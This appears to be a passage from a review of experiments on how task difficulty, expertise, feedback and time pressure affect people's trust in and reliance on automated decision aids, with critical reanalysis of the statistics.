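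In Experiment 1, with 72 psychology students, the aid was right on 28 of the 32 problems that needed a turn. The students knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. They accepted 82% of its correct advice to turn right but 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which went against the rule. In an earlier study, where the aid's calculations ignored the rule, people accepted 48% of the advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues think acceptance rose because the new participants knew the aid took the rule into account.

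Experiment 2 tested the effect of difficulty on 56 other students. A problem counted as hard if the ships would pass very close together without a turn, because that makes it difficult to tell which way it is safer to turn. This time the aid was right on only 24 of the 32 problems, and the researchers put most of its errors on the hard ones. Half of the students also saw how confident the aid supposedly was.

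| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Problems with wrong advice | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Confidence shown | 75–80% | 70–74% | 65–69% |
| Advice accepted | 81% | 73% | 64% |

Showing the aid's confidence made no significant difference to acceptance, which was 75% with the display and 72% without it. The display may not have helped because the stated confidence varied too little. It stayed between 65% and 80%, although the aid was right on every easy problem and on only 58% of the hard ones.

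### Whether lost trust explains the drop

Pharmer and colleagues argue that students followed the aid less on hard problems because they learned from the scores that it was less reliable there, and so trusted it less. The experiment did not test this explanation, because students rated their trust only once, at the end, and not separately for hard problems.

Other results in the paper give it little support. The aid made twice as many errors in Experiment 2 as in Experiment 1, but there is no sign that this reduced trust overall. Trust averaged 7.2 out of 10 for students who saw the aid's confidence and 8.1 for those who didn't, compared with about 7.4 in Experiment 1. Students also accepted correct advice no less often, at 75% compared with 72%. These comparisons are rough because the two experiments used different groups of students.

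Much of the drop may reflect the larger share of wrong advice on hard problems. Students accepted about 57% of wrong advice overall. If they had accepted 81% of correct advice and 57% of wrong advice at every level of difficulty, acceptance would have been 81% on easy problems, 74% on medium ones and 71% on hard ones. That accounts for about 10 of the 16 points by which acceptance fell. The other 6 or so points suggest that students also rejected more correct advice on hard problems, and the paper reports a significant drop between medium and hard ones.

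Even this lower acceptance doesn't necessarily mean that students gave the advice less weight on hard problems. Suppose that, working alone, they would have chosen the right direction on 80% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. If they had ignored the aid, they would have agreed with it on 80% of the easy problems but only about 52% of the hard ones. Acceptance actually fell to 64%, so under these invented figures the aid would have influenced students more on the hard problems. The experiment had no group without an aid, so we can't tell whether this happened.

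It is also unclear how students could have noticed the aid's errors. When the advice was wrong, students who followed it passed farther from the other ship (56 to 58 pixels on average) than those who overruled it (about 21). The paper doesn't explain this odd result. The score may still have shown that the advice was poor, because it also counted efficiency and rule-following.

Pharmer and colleagues also suggest that the students may have been overconfident on hard problems. If so, they didn't doubt themselves enough to want more help.

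The paper treats the drop in acceptance as harmful because the ships also passed closer together on hard problems. But those were the problems on which the ships were going to pass closest anyway. Rejecting the advice was not obviously a mistake either, since the aid was right on only 7 of the 12 hard problems, little better than choosing left or right at random.

### Choosing whether to switch an aid on

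In Patton's study, participants did a task by hand and with an aid, then chose whether to have the aid for further trials. Switching an aid on is a weaker commitment than following its advice, since people can still ignore its recommendations.

In the warehouse experiment, 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while matching packages by their barcodes. The aid signaled when a truck was full and was right 86% of the time. Patton made the job harder by using barcodes that looked alike. This lowered accuracy from 93% to 81% at matching packages and from 63% to 57% at dispatching trucks. Yet the share of students who switched the aid on did not differ significantly between the harder version (60%) and the easier one (55%).

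The aid helped only with the trucks, but it was the barcodes that had become harder. Students had less attention to spare for the trucks, but may not have realized they were dispatching them less accurately. Difficulty here differs from workload, which Patton describes as the mental resources a task requires compared with those a person has available. A second task can increase workload even if the task the aid supports hasn't changed.

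In the next experiment, the aid helped with the task that became harder. Fifty people recruited online steered a ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. After 6 to 35 moves, participants had to name the hostile ship and say what it was doing. The aid highlighted suspicious ships in yellow or red. By the end of a trial, it had highlighted the hostile ship 89% of the time with 5 other ships and 62% with 20, but it sometimes highlighted other ships too.

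| | 5 ships | 10 ships | 15 ships | 20 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the aid | 36% | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| Right answers with the aid | 54% | 39% | 43% | 35% |
| Trials with the aid switched on by choice | 52% | 55% | 59% | 63% |

Participants used the aid slightly more as the number of ships rose, but the overall effect was not significant (p = 0.13). Patton then compared only the easiest and hardest levels and found a significant difference (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence because the comparison singled out the largest gap after the overall test found no significant effect.

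The aid raised accuracy by 18 points with 5 ships and by 19 points with 20 ships, so it was about as useful with 20 even though it was less accurate. Using it took only a click, and participants would have benefited from switching it on every time. People who were worse at the task without help didn't use it more (r = 0.007).

A further experiment, with 86 people and 2, 15 or 28 ships, gave a clearer result. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, the task's difficulty, their trust in the aid, and their confidence in finding the hostile ship without it.

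| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated difficulty | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Self-confidence | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Trust in the aid | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Trials with the aid switched on by choice | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid increased greatly between 2 and 15 ships, which was highly significant, but the small increase between 15 and 28 ships was not. Difficulty ratings followed the same pattern. Self-confidence fell sharply as the number of ships increased, while trust hardly changed. The hostile-ship experiments therefore support the claim that people use an aid more when a task is hard, at least if the task becomes much harder.

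### Trust compared with self-confidence

Patton's explanation builds on work by Lee and Moray (1992), who proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand.

This means that harder problems can make people use an aid either more or less. People can trust an aid less and still use it more, as long as they lose even more confidence in themselves. Suppose that on an easy problem someone rates their trust in the aid at 8 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 7, so they use the aid. If a hard problem lowers their trust to 7 and their self-confidence to 3, they have much more reason to use it. But if their trust drops to 5 and their self-confidence only to 6, they will prefer to work alone.

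In the warehouse experiment, students who never switched the aid on had much more confidence in themselves than trust in the aid, and the gap was smallest among those who always used it. In the experiment with 2, 15 or 28 ships, trust minus self-confidence correlated with use at r = 0.32, which explains only about 10% of the variation in use. Self-confidence alone predicted use almost as well (r = −0.28), but trust alone was a much weaker predictor (r = 0.12).

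Since trust adds so little, subtracting self-confidence from it may not be worthwhile. The difference also combines the measurement errors of both ratings. Patton asked people directly whether they or the aid were better at the task, but their answers predicted use less well (r = 0.24) than the difference did.

A statistical analysis of the same experiment found that people used the aid more when there were more ships and when they were less confident in themselves. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with roughly one-third lower odds of switching it on. Ratings of workload and difficulty didn't predict use once the analysis included these factors, although the dissertation's abstract reports that perceived workload influenced use. Average workload and average use both rose with the number of ships, but people who found the task more demanding than others did weren't more likely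 to use the aid.

These results don't prove that low self-confidence makes people use an aid, because participants gave their ratings after choosing. Some may have become more confident because they had managed without the aid. The noisy-image experiments are better evidence of this effect, because people rated their confidence before they saw the classifier's label. Patton also mentions an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) in which trust affected acceptance but self-confidence did not. The aid in that experiment was always on, and Patton suggests that deciding whether to follow advice may differ from deciding whether to have an aid.

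*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, interprets one of its findings in the same way as Lee and Moray. People who thought highly of a face recognition system improved more when they could use it. But the questions weren't directly about trust, and people answered them at the end, when they already knew how the task had gone.

### Tasks that are harder than they feel

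People often misjudge how hard a task is. Students in the warehouse experiment were about as confident in the harder version as in the easier one, although they did worse and rated its workload slightly higher. Patton cites a driving study by Horrey and others (2009) in which people drove worse while doing a second task but rated the driving as no more difficult.

Patton tried to change how hard a task felt without changing the task. In the experiment with 2, 15 or 28 ships, everyone worked with 15 ships, but one group had just worked with 2 and the other with 28. The 15 ships were expected to seem harder after 2 than after 28, but the two groups' difficulty ratings didn't differ significantly (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5, respectively), and neither did their use of the aid. Because the manipulation failed, the experiment can't show whether perceived difficulty alone affects use. Schwark and colleagues'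 experiment with announcements before each letter search provides more direct evidence that it does.

People may also misjudge how hard a task is for the aid. Driggs (2023), in *Judgments of difficulty in the presence of automation*, had 80 people alternate between searching for targets themselves and watching an automated system do the same task. After each of 280 trials, they judged whether it had been easier or harder than the one before. Those who started by doing the task themselves thought it was easier for the system than for them, and over time they paid less attention to the system's misses when judging difficulty. Those who started by watching found the task easier throughout, even when doing it themselves.

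If people assume that a hard task is easy for the aid, their own difficulties give them no reason to trust it less. They should then use it more on hard problems, even if it also performs worse on them. People who have watched an aid work first may underestimate the task and see less need for help. This fits a result from the warehouse experiment that surprised Patton. Students who first did the job by hand chose to switch the aid on 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had started with the aid. However, the two groups were about equally self-confident, so lower self-confidence can't explain the difference. Patton suggests that students who had worked alone first could see more clearly how much the aid helped.

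*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams (2025)* proposes that difficulty affects people's use of automation by changing whether they think they are better or worse than average. People typically rate themselves above average at easy tasks and below average at hard ones. But several studies Patton cites found that people also overestimate how well they have done, especially on difficult tasks. Someone can make both mistakes at once by expecting to get 60% right when they will get 40%, while assuming everyone else will get 70%. Whether they then use an aid depends on whether they expect it to do as well as those other people or to struggle as they do.

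### Workload in the cockpit

Pilots do several tasks at once, so an aid can be useful even if none of the tasks is hard. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who handled four tasks at the same time, such as tracking a target and managing fuel-like resources. The aviators could hand any task to an automated system, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

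Participants were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't. Their trust ratings didn't predict whether they followed prompts or how long they left the automation on. They also used the automation about equally when it was 70% and 90% reliable.

The study had so few aviators that it could easily have missed an effect of trust. Each trial mixed light and heavy task demands, and the study compared only two orders of presenting them. Finding no difference between the orders therefore doesn't mean that demand had no effect.

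Using the automation more improved the aviators' scores but didn't lower their workload ratings, possibly because they kept checking what it was doing.

### Trust moves more than behaviour

Many studies measure either trust or acceptance but not both. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), reviewed studies that measured both and found that an aid's reliability affected trust about twice as much as acceptance.

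An earlier version of the review in Patton's dissertation gives an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and acceptance. By this figure, differences in trust explain about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though some came from as few as six people. The correlations in the ship-steering experiments were unusually high, at 0.45 in Experiment 1 and 0.59 and 0.67 for the two groups in Experiment 2.

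Losing trust can still make people follow an aid less, even when trust and acceptance are only weakly correlated across people. One person may rate every aid at 8 and another may rate every aid at 5, yet both may follow an aid less after seeing it fail. The studies that changed an aid's reliability are better evidence, and in them trust and acceptance rose together, though by different amounts.

If an aid's errors affect acceptance half as much as they affect trust, a researcher needs about four times as many participants to detect the effect on acceptance. With two separate groups, about 26 people per group would usually be enough to detect a large effect on trust, but an effect half that size would require about 100 per group. A small study can therefore detect that errors on hard problems lower trust but miss that they also lower acceptance. Measuring only trust will also tend to exaggerate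 how much the errors change what people do.

Workload may have the opposite pattern. Pharmer and colleagues point out that a high workload can make people accept more advice without trusting the aid more, in which case trust ratings would not show the change. The evidence is thin. Patton found only three usable studies that varied workload and measured trust and either the use of automation or how closely people watched it. Under a heavier workload, trust was higher in one study, lower in another, and unchanged in the third.

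### Why difficulty had opposite effects on the two kinds of ship task

The two sets of experiments measured different behaviour. Students in the collision task counted as accepting advice only if they turned the way the aid recommended, so their agreement could fall on hard problems just because their own choices were worse. Participants in the hostile-ship task only had to switch the aid on, which they could do before forming an opinion. Being unsure was a reason to switch it on, and people in the face-matching experiments likewise tended to ask for the system's verdict when they were undecided.

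The aids also differed in how useful they were on hard problems. When there are only two directions to turn, an aid that is right 58% of the time is of little use, because guessing would be right about half the time. The task with 20 ships and two kinds of hostile behaviour has 40 possible answers, and people working alone find the right one 16% of the time, so an aid that highlights the right ship 62% of the time helps them a great deal. An aid can therefore become less accurate on harder problems and still become more useful, if its user's accuracy falls further.

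Difficulty was also easier to see in the hostile-ship task. Watching 28 ships is obviously harder than watching 2, whereas students in the collision task had to judge two moving courses to know that a problem was hard. But the hostile-ship participants had more trouble seeing the aid's mistakes. They learned whether their final answer was right, but not which ship was hostile, so after a wrong answer they couldn't always tell whether the mistake was theirs or the aid's.

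Apart from these differences, harder tasks should raise acceptance if people lose more confidence in themselves than in the aid, and lower it if the reverse is true. Neither set of experiments separated the two effects, because the aid got worse whenever the task got harder.

An experiment could separate the effects of self-doubt from those of learning from the aid's errors. One group would use an aid that is equally accurate on easy and hard problems, and another would use an aid that fails mainly on hard ones. On each trial, participants would answer alone, rate their confidence in themselves and in the aid, choose whether to see its advice, and then answer again. If self-doubt drives acceptance, both groups should ask for advice more often on hard problems from the start. If people also learn from the aid's errors, the group whose aid fails on hard problems should gradually become less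 willing to change their answers on those problems, even if they still ask for its advice.

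## What the cases share and what does not carry over between occupations

Students steering ships accepted less advice when the problems were harder, but people searching for a hostile ship used their aid more. Results from experiments on other tasks conflict just as much. The table shows what changed in each experiment when the task became harder. A dash means there is no result.

| Experiment | What made the task harder | Did the aid get worse? | Could people see its errors? | Trust | Acceptance | Selectivity |
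|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwark and colleagues: letter search | Announcement before each trial | – | – | – | Rose | – |
| Vohra: face matching, students | Message before the task | No | – | – | No change | – |
| Huegli and colleagues: baggage, certified screeners | Electronics in packed bags | No | Rarely | – | True alarms: 58% to 46%. All advice: 82% to 87% | 72 to 79 points |
| Ingram and colleagues: photographs, mostly students | Blur | No | Mainly on clear pictures | Fell after right labels, rose after wrong ones | 47% to 46% | 80 to 29 points |
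| Spain, and Spain and Bliss: radar images, students | Heavier noise | No | Yes, from feedback | Fell slightly | 51% to 64% at 50% confidence | 24 to 3 points at 50% confidence |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues: photographs | Heavier noise | Probably | – | – | More switching | – |
| Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues: signal detection | Signals harder to tell apart | No | – | – | Further below the best possible use | – |
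| Farooq and de Vreese: AI-generated images, British adults | More realistic images | No | It made none | – | 34% to 41% changed answers | – |
| Pharmer and colleagues: ship steering, students | Closer collision courses | Yes | Partly, from scores | – | 81% to 64% | – |
| Patton: hostile ships | More ships | Yes | Partly | Little change | Aid switched on: 45% to 83% | – |

Acceptance rose in five of these experiments, stayed level in two and fell in one. That count is a poor guide because the experimenters measured different things. Patton counted how often people switched an aid on, Farooq and de Vreese counted changed answers, and Spain counted every report of a target. Some of the increases could also have happened without people giving the aid more weight.

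There are only three results for selectivity. It fell sharply in the two experiments where blur or noise kept people from seeing what was in the picture, but rose a little among the baggage screeners, even though they found fewer bombs.

The screeners are also the only participants in the table who did a version of their own job. Their experiment differed from the others in how common targets were, what the aid reported and whether participants got feedback, so we can't attribute its unusual results to their occupation.

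### The same kind of error in two settings

Giving people similar tasks in different settings is a better test of whether results carry over. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social-media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched a classifier label 14 images, then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The classifier made no errors for some people and raised one false alarm for the rest. The false alarm was either severe or mild, and came first, last or somewhere in between.

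Trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned to severe errors and 3.27 in those assigned to mild ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The setting had no significant effect on trust.

Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving in the military setting, but their overall analysis found no significant interaction involving the setting. In the military setting, a severe error at the end left trust significantly lower, by more than 0.8 points, than among people who had seen no errors. Among the moderators, the drop was 0.55 points compared with one error-free group and 0.28 compared with another, and neither was significant. Finding a significant drop in only one setting doesn't show that the drops differ. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, and the two error-free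 groups of moderators differed from each other by 0.27 points, so chance alone can produce gaps of that size.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that error severity affects trust than that the setting does. It didn't vary image difficulty or measure acceptance of advice, so it can't show whether difficulty affects military operators and moderators in the same way.

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed earlier experiments to compare behaviour in two settings. In one, 244 people without special expertise made judgements about art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology made judgements in their own field. Both groups made 24 judgements, answering before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was wrong five times.

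| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34% | 44% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 31% | 10% |

Wrong advice lowered the non-experts' accuracy by 17 percentage points and the professionals' by 7. Both the task and the participants differed between the two experiments, so either could explain the larger drop, and Liu treats the difference only as a description of those experiments.

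The professionals changed their answers less often than the non-experts, whether the advice was right or wrong. When the advice was wrong, they gave up 15% of their right answers, compared with 33% for the non-experts. When it was right, they corrected 10% of their wrong answers, compared with 31%. Neither group seems to have followed right advice more readily than wrong advice, so the professionals' smaller losses from wrong advice don't mean that they were better at recognizing it.

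That may have lost them more right answers than it saved, because 19 of the 24 pieces of advice were right. Suppose both groups had initially got half of those 19 judgements wrong. At the rates in the table, right advice would have corrected about 2.9 errors for each non-expert and 1.0 for each professional. Wrong advice would have lost each non-expert about 0.9 right answers and each professional about 0.4. Overall, the aid would have given each non-expert two more right answers, but each professional only 0.6.

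### Difficult prescriptions

Two experiments on prescribing give little support to the idea, often assumed by writers on medicine, that difficulty makes doctors follow computers too readily. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, for example, lists high workload, complex tasks and lack of time as conditions that raise the likelihood of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for information oneself.

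In a doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) gave 26 British general practitioners 20 written cases of medium or high difficulty. The doctors chose a treatment, saw simulated advice that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer. The advice raised the share of right answers from 50% to 58%.

The doctors were less accurate and less confident on the hard cases. They also changed their answers somewhat more often, but the evidence for this is weak. The reported p-value of 0.06 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. Difficulty did not significantly affect how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but this happened only 27 times in the whole experiment, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

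The doctors also had trouble telling good advice from bad. They changed a wrong answer to a right one 68 times, which was 72% of the changes that affected accuracy. We would expect about the same share if they had followed advice regardless of its quality, since 70% of it was right.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested a system closer to a baggage alarm, one that warns of dangerous prescriptions. The 120 participants, all in their last two years of medical school, each entered prescriptions for nine imaginary patients. Simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information, while complex cases had eight medicines and 17 pieces. Every case included one dangerous prescription. The system warned about it in a third of the cases, missed it and warned about a safe medicine instead in another third, and gave no warnings in the rest.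 Students could check every warning in a drug reference.

| | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous prescription, no system | 46% | 48% |
| Missed it despite a correct warning | 8% | 9% |
| Missed it when the system missed it too | 79% | 75% |
| Left out the safe medicine, no system | 3% | 13% |
| Left it out after a false warning | 69% | 64% |

Case complexity did not significantly affect how often students followed a false warning or missed an error that the system also missed. Their selectivity, calculated from how often they followed correct and false warnings, was also similar, at 23 points for simple cases and 27 for complex ones.

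But the complex cases were barely harder to get right, since students without the system missed the dangerous prescription about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. The experiment therefore shows that giving people more information doesn't necessarily make them follow an aid more, but we can learn little from it about cases in which unaided people make more errors. A further analysis found that students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if overload made them depend on the system.

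Doctors can also follow bad advice about images. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, mentions an experiment in which radiologists misclassified mammograms after a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. That doesn't show whether they did so more often on difficult mammograms. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often radiologists misread each mammogram without advice and compare how often they follow right and wrong advice on easy and difficult ones.

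### Hard tasks with advice that people can check

Two experiments on other kinds of task did find that people used AI more, or accepted more of its errors, when the task was harder. In *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024), participants searched a map of 2,000 social-media posts for reports of illness during a fictional epidemic. After they tagged three posts, an AI suggested ten others and updated its suggestions after every further choice. About 36% of the posts were relevant in the easy version and 9% in the hard one, where the AI was also less accurate.

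The 307 participants with access to the AI acted on one of its suggestions 50% of the time in the easy version and 57% of the time in the hard one. The difference was statistically significant, but difficulty explained only about 1.4% of the variation in how much people used the suggestions. Participants used the AI more in the hard version even though they rated their trust in it very slightly lower.

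Coincidence could explain part of the increase. There were about 720 relevant posts in the easy version and 180 in the hard one. If all ten suggestions are relevant, someone who picks a relevant post without looking at the suggestions has a 1.4% chance of picking a suggested one in the easy version and a 5.6% chance in the hard one. If people made half of their choices this way, coincidence would account for about 2 of the 7 percentage points.

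Ha and colleagues also conclude that people relied on the AI too much in the hard version. Of the suggestions people accepted, 3.0% were irrelevant in the hard version and 1.5% in the easy one. But a less accurate AI makes more irrelevant suggestions, so this share can rise even if people are equally careful in both versions. Both figures are very low, probably because people could read each post before they tagged it.

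In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues made a task harder while keeping the AI's accuracy at 80%. In their first experiment, 340 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted its wrong answers more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The estimated difference was 3.97 (95% credible interval 2.53 to 5.48), probably in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes, which would make it very large. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain much of this difference, because someone who solves 80% of mazes alone would choose the same wrong exit as the AI only about 7% of the time.

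Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a way of saving effort. In another experiment, they paid people 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze solved correctly, and people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the pay was higher (a difference of 0.93). People who followed the AI only because they doubted themselves would have had little reason to follow it less when the bonus was larger.

Making the advice easier to check also helped. Marking the AI's route on the maze led people to accept fewer of its wrong answers in the largest mazes (a difference of 1.74), but had no clear effect in smaller ones. Another version turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, which made the error easy to see even though the maze was still hard to solve. None of the 15 participants in that version accepted a wrong answer.

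Blur makes a task harder and also makes the advice harder to check, and a bigger bonus can't restore the missing detail. So the maze results are more likely to apply to a doctor who could look up a drug than to an officer with a blurred photograph. The blurred-picture experiment, in which participants became less selective, is a better guide for that officer.

Solving mazes is an artificial task. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn that results from such tasks may not apply to real ones, although artificial tasks give researchers more control. They say that differences in risk, required expertise and subjectivity affect whether a result generalizes. Judging a prescription, for instance, is more subjective than checking whether a bag contains a knife. When Goddard asked three experts to mark a sample of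 the doctors' answers as right or wrong, they agreed only 85% of the time.

### Prevalence and the cost of errors

How often people act on alarms also depends on how common targets are, because a smaller share of alarms are true when targets are rare. In the 2020 baggage experiment, screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If screeners usually do this, they will act on a far smaller share of alarms at an airport than in a laboratory where half the bags contain a weapon.

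The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues has the same problem. Every patient had a dangerous prescription, and about half of the warnings were true. If dangerous prescriptions were much rarer on a hospital ward, most warnings there might be false, and doctors might learn to dismiss them.

Researchers can also confuse prevalence with difficulty. Ha and colleagues made their task harder by making relevant posts rarer, which slowed people down but did not make individual posts harder to judge. Their result is therefore better evidence about searching for rare items than about unclear images.

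Jobs also differ in how much harm errors do. A moderator's false alarm removes a harmless picture, and a miss may expose a child to a harmful one, whereas a baggage screener's miss could lead to the loss of a plane. The experiments suggest that these differences affect trust and reliance. Severe errors lowered trust more than mild ones, and higher pay made people accept fewer wrong answers about mazes. In the letter search that Zhang and colleagues describe, higher rewards made people rely more on themselves.

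None of these experiments made misses more serious than false alarms, or the reverse. In theory, as misses become more serious, people should act on more alarms and be slower to treat the absence of an alarm as safe. An experiment that pays the same bonus for every right answer can't show whether they do.

### Expertise

Most of the evidence comes from novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the field or of AI. Goddard's thesis shows how hard it can be to recruit professionals. A mailing company sent invitations to 3,005 general practitioners, and 23 clicked through to the study's website. Goddard had already dropped a planned test of time pressure because almost nobody had signed up.

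Experienced people seem to change their answers less. Among Goddard's doctors, those who had practised longer changed fewer answers (a rank correlation of −0.61), but they weren't significantly more accurate before they saw the advice. They may have been more set in their views without being better at the task. The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* describes an X-ray experiment in which radiologists trusted an AI's advice less than physicians with less experience of such images did. The dermatology professionals also changed few answers.

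The certified baggage screeners tested by Chavaillaz and colleagues agreed with their aid more often than students did, but perhaps only because the screeners were better at finding the weapons on their own.

Expertise also changes which images are hard. A bag image that students find difficult would probably be easy for most certified screeners. Researchers who want to apply a result about hard images to a profession therefore need to measure difficulty with people from that profession.

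### Feedback and time pressure

Feedback is much more common in laboratories than at checkpoints. It can teach people how accurate an aid usually is, but it comes too late to show them whether the advice they are considering is wrong. The students in the radar experiment got feedback on every image, and heavy noise still removed nearly all their selectivity.

Habits formed with a good aid can also persist when the aid gets worse. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which people made 30 chess decisions with advice that was 80% accurate for the first 20 and 20% accurate for the last 10. Before the accuracy dropped, they chose good moves 70% of the time. This fell to 21% over the next five decisions and recovered only to 33% over the last five. Their choices before they saw the advice showed no such drop, so the bad advice was the likely cause. Someone who has learned to trust a classifier on clear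 pictures could likewise keep trusting it when the pictures become blurred.

The evidence that time pressure makes people depend more on aids is weaker than usually assumed. Rieger and colleagues found no sign that novices depended more on the aid when they had 5 seconds instead of 10 to search a bag. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students followed 60% of false warnings in simple prescribing cases interrupted by a dose calculation, and 69% in uninterrupted ones. The difference wasn't significant, but it was in the opposite direction to the one usually assumed. An interruption differs from a deadline, though, because the students could take as long as they needed afterwards.

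Time pressure should matter most when a longer look would reveal the AI's error. A person with a few more minutes could check the AI's answer to a large maze, but extra time would do little to help someone looking at a heavily blurred face.

### Whether people and aids fail on the same items

Suppose a person is right about 80 of 100 images and an aid is right about 90. If their errors are unrelated, the person knows the right answer to about eight of the ten images that the aid gets wrong. If the aid fails only on images that the person also gets wrong, a person checking its answers can't correct any of its errors, even though the aid is equally reliable in both cases.

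In one of the experiments that Liu reanalysed, 258 people planned trips of varying complexity. Their accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across the six versions of the task, but their accuracy before the advice had varied in much the same way. Once Liu took those first answers into account, complexity no longer had a significant effect (p = 0.12). Wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average. Most of the errors people made on complex trips after wrong advice were therefore errors they had already made before seeing it.

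When researchers simulate an aid, they choose which items it gets wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors evenly across mazes with short, medium and long solutions so that participants wouldn't notice a pattern. Seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI. A real aid might fail mainly on images that are also too blurred for its users, who would then catch fewer of its errors than the experiment suggests. An aid trained on noisy images might instead do best where people do worst, and users would lose more by overruling it. An employer could find out which is the case by asking staff to judge a sample of images without the aid and counting how many they judge correctly among those the aid gets wrong.
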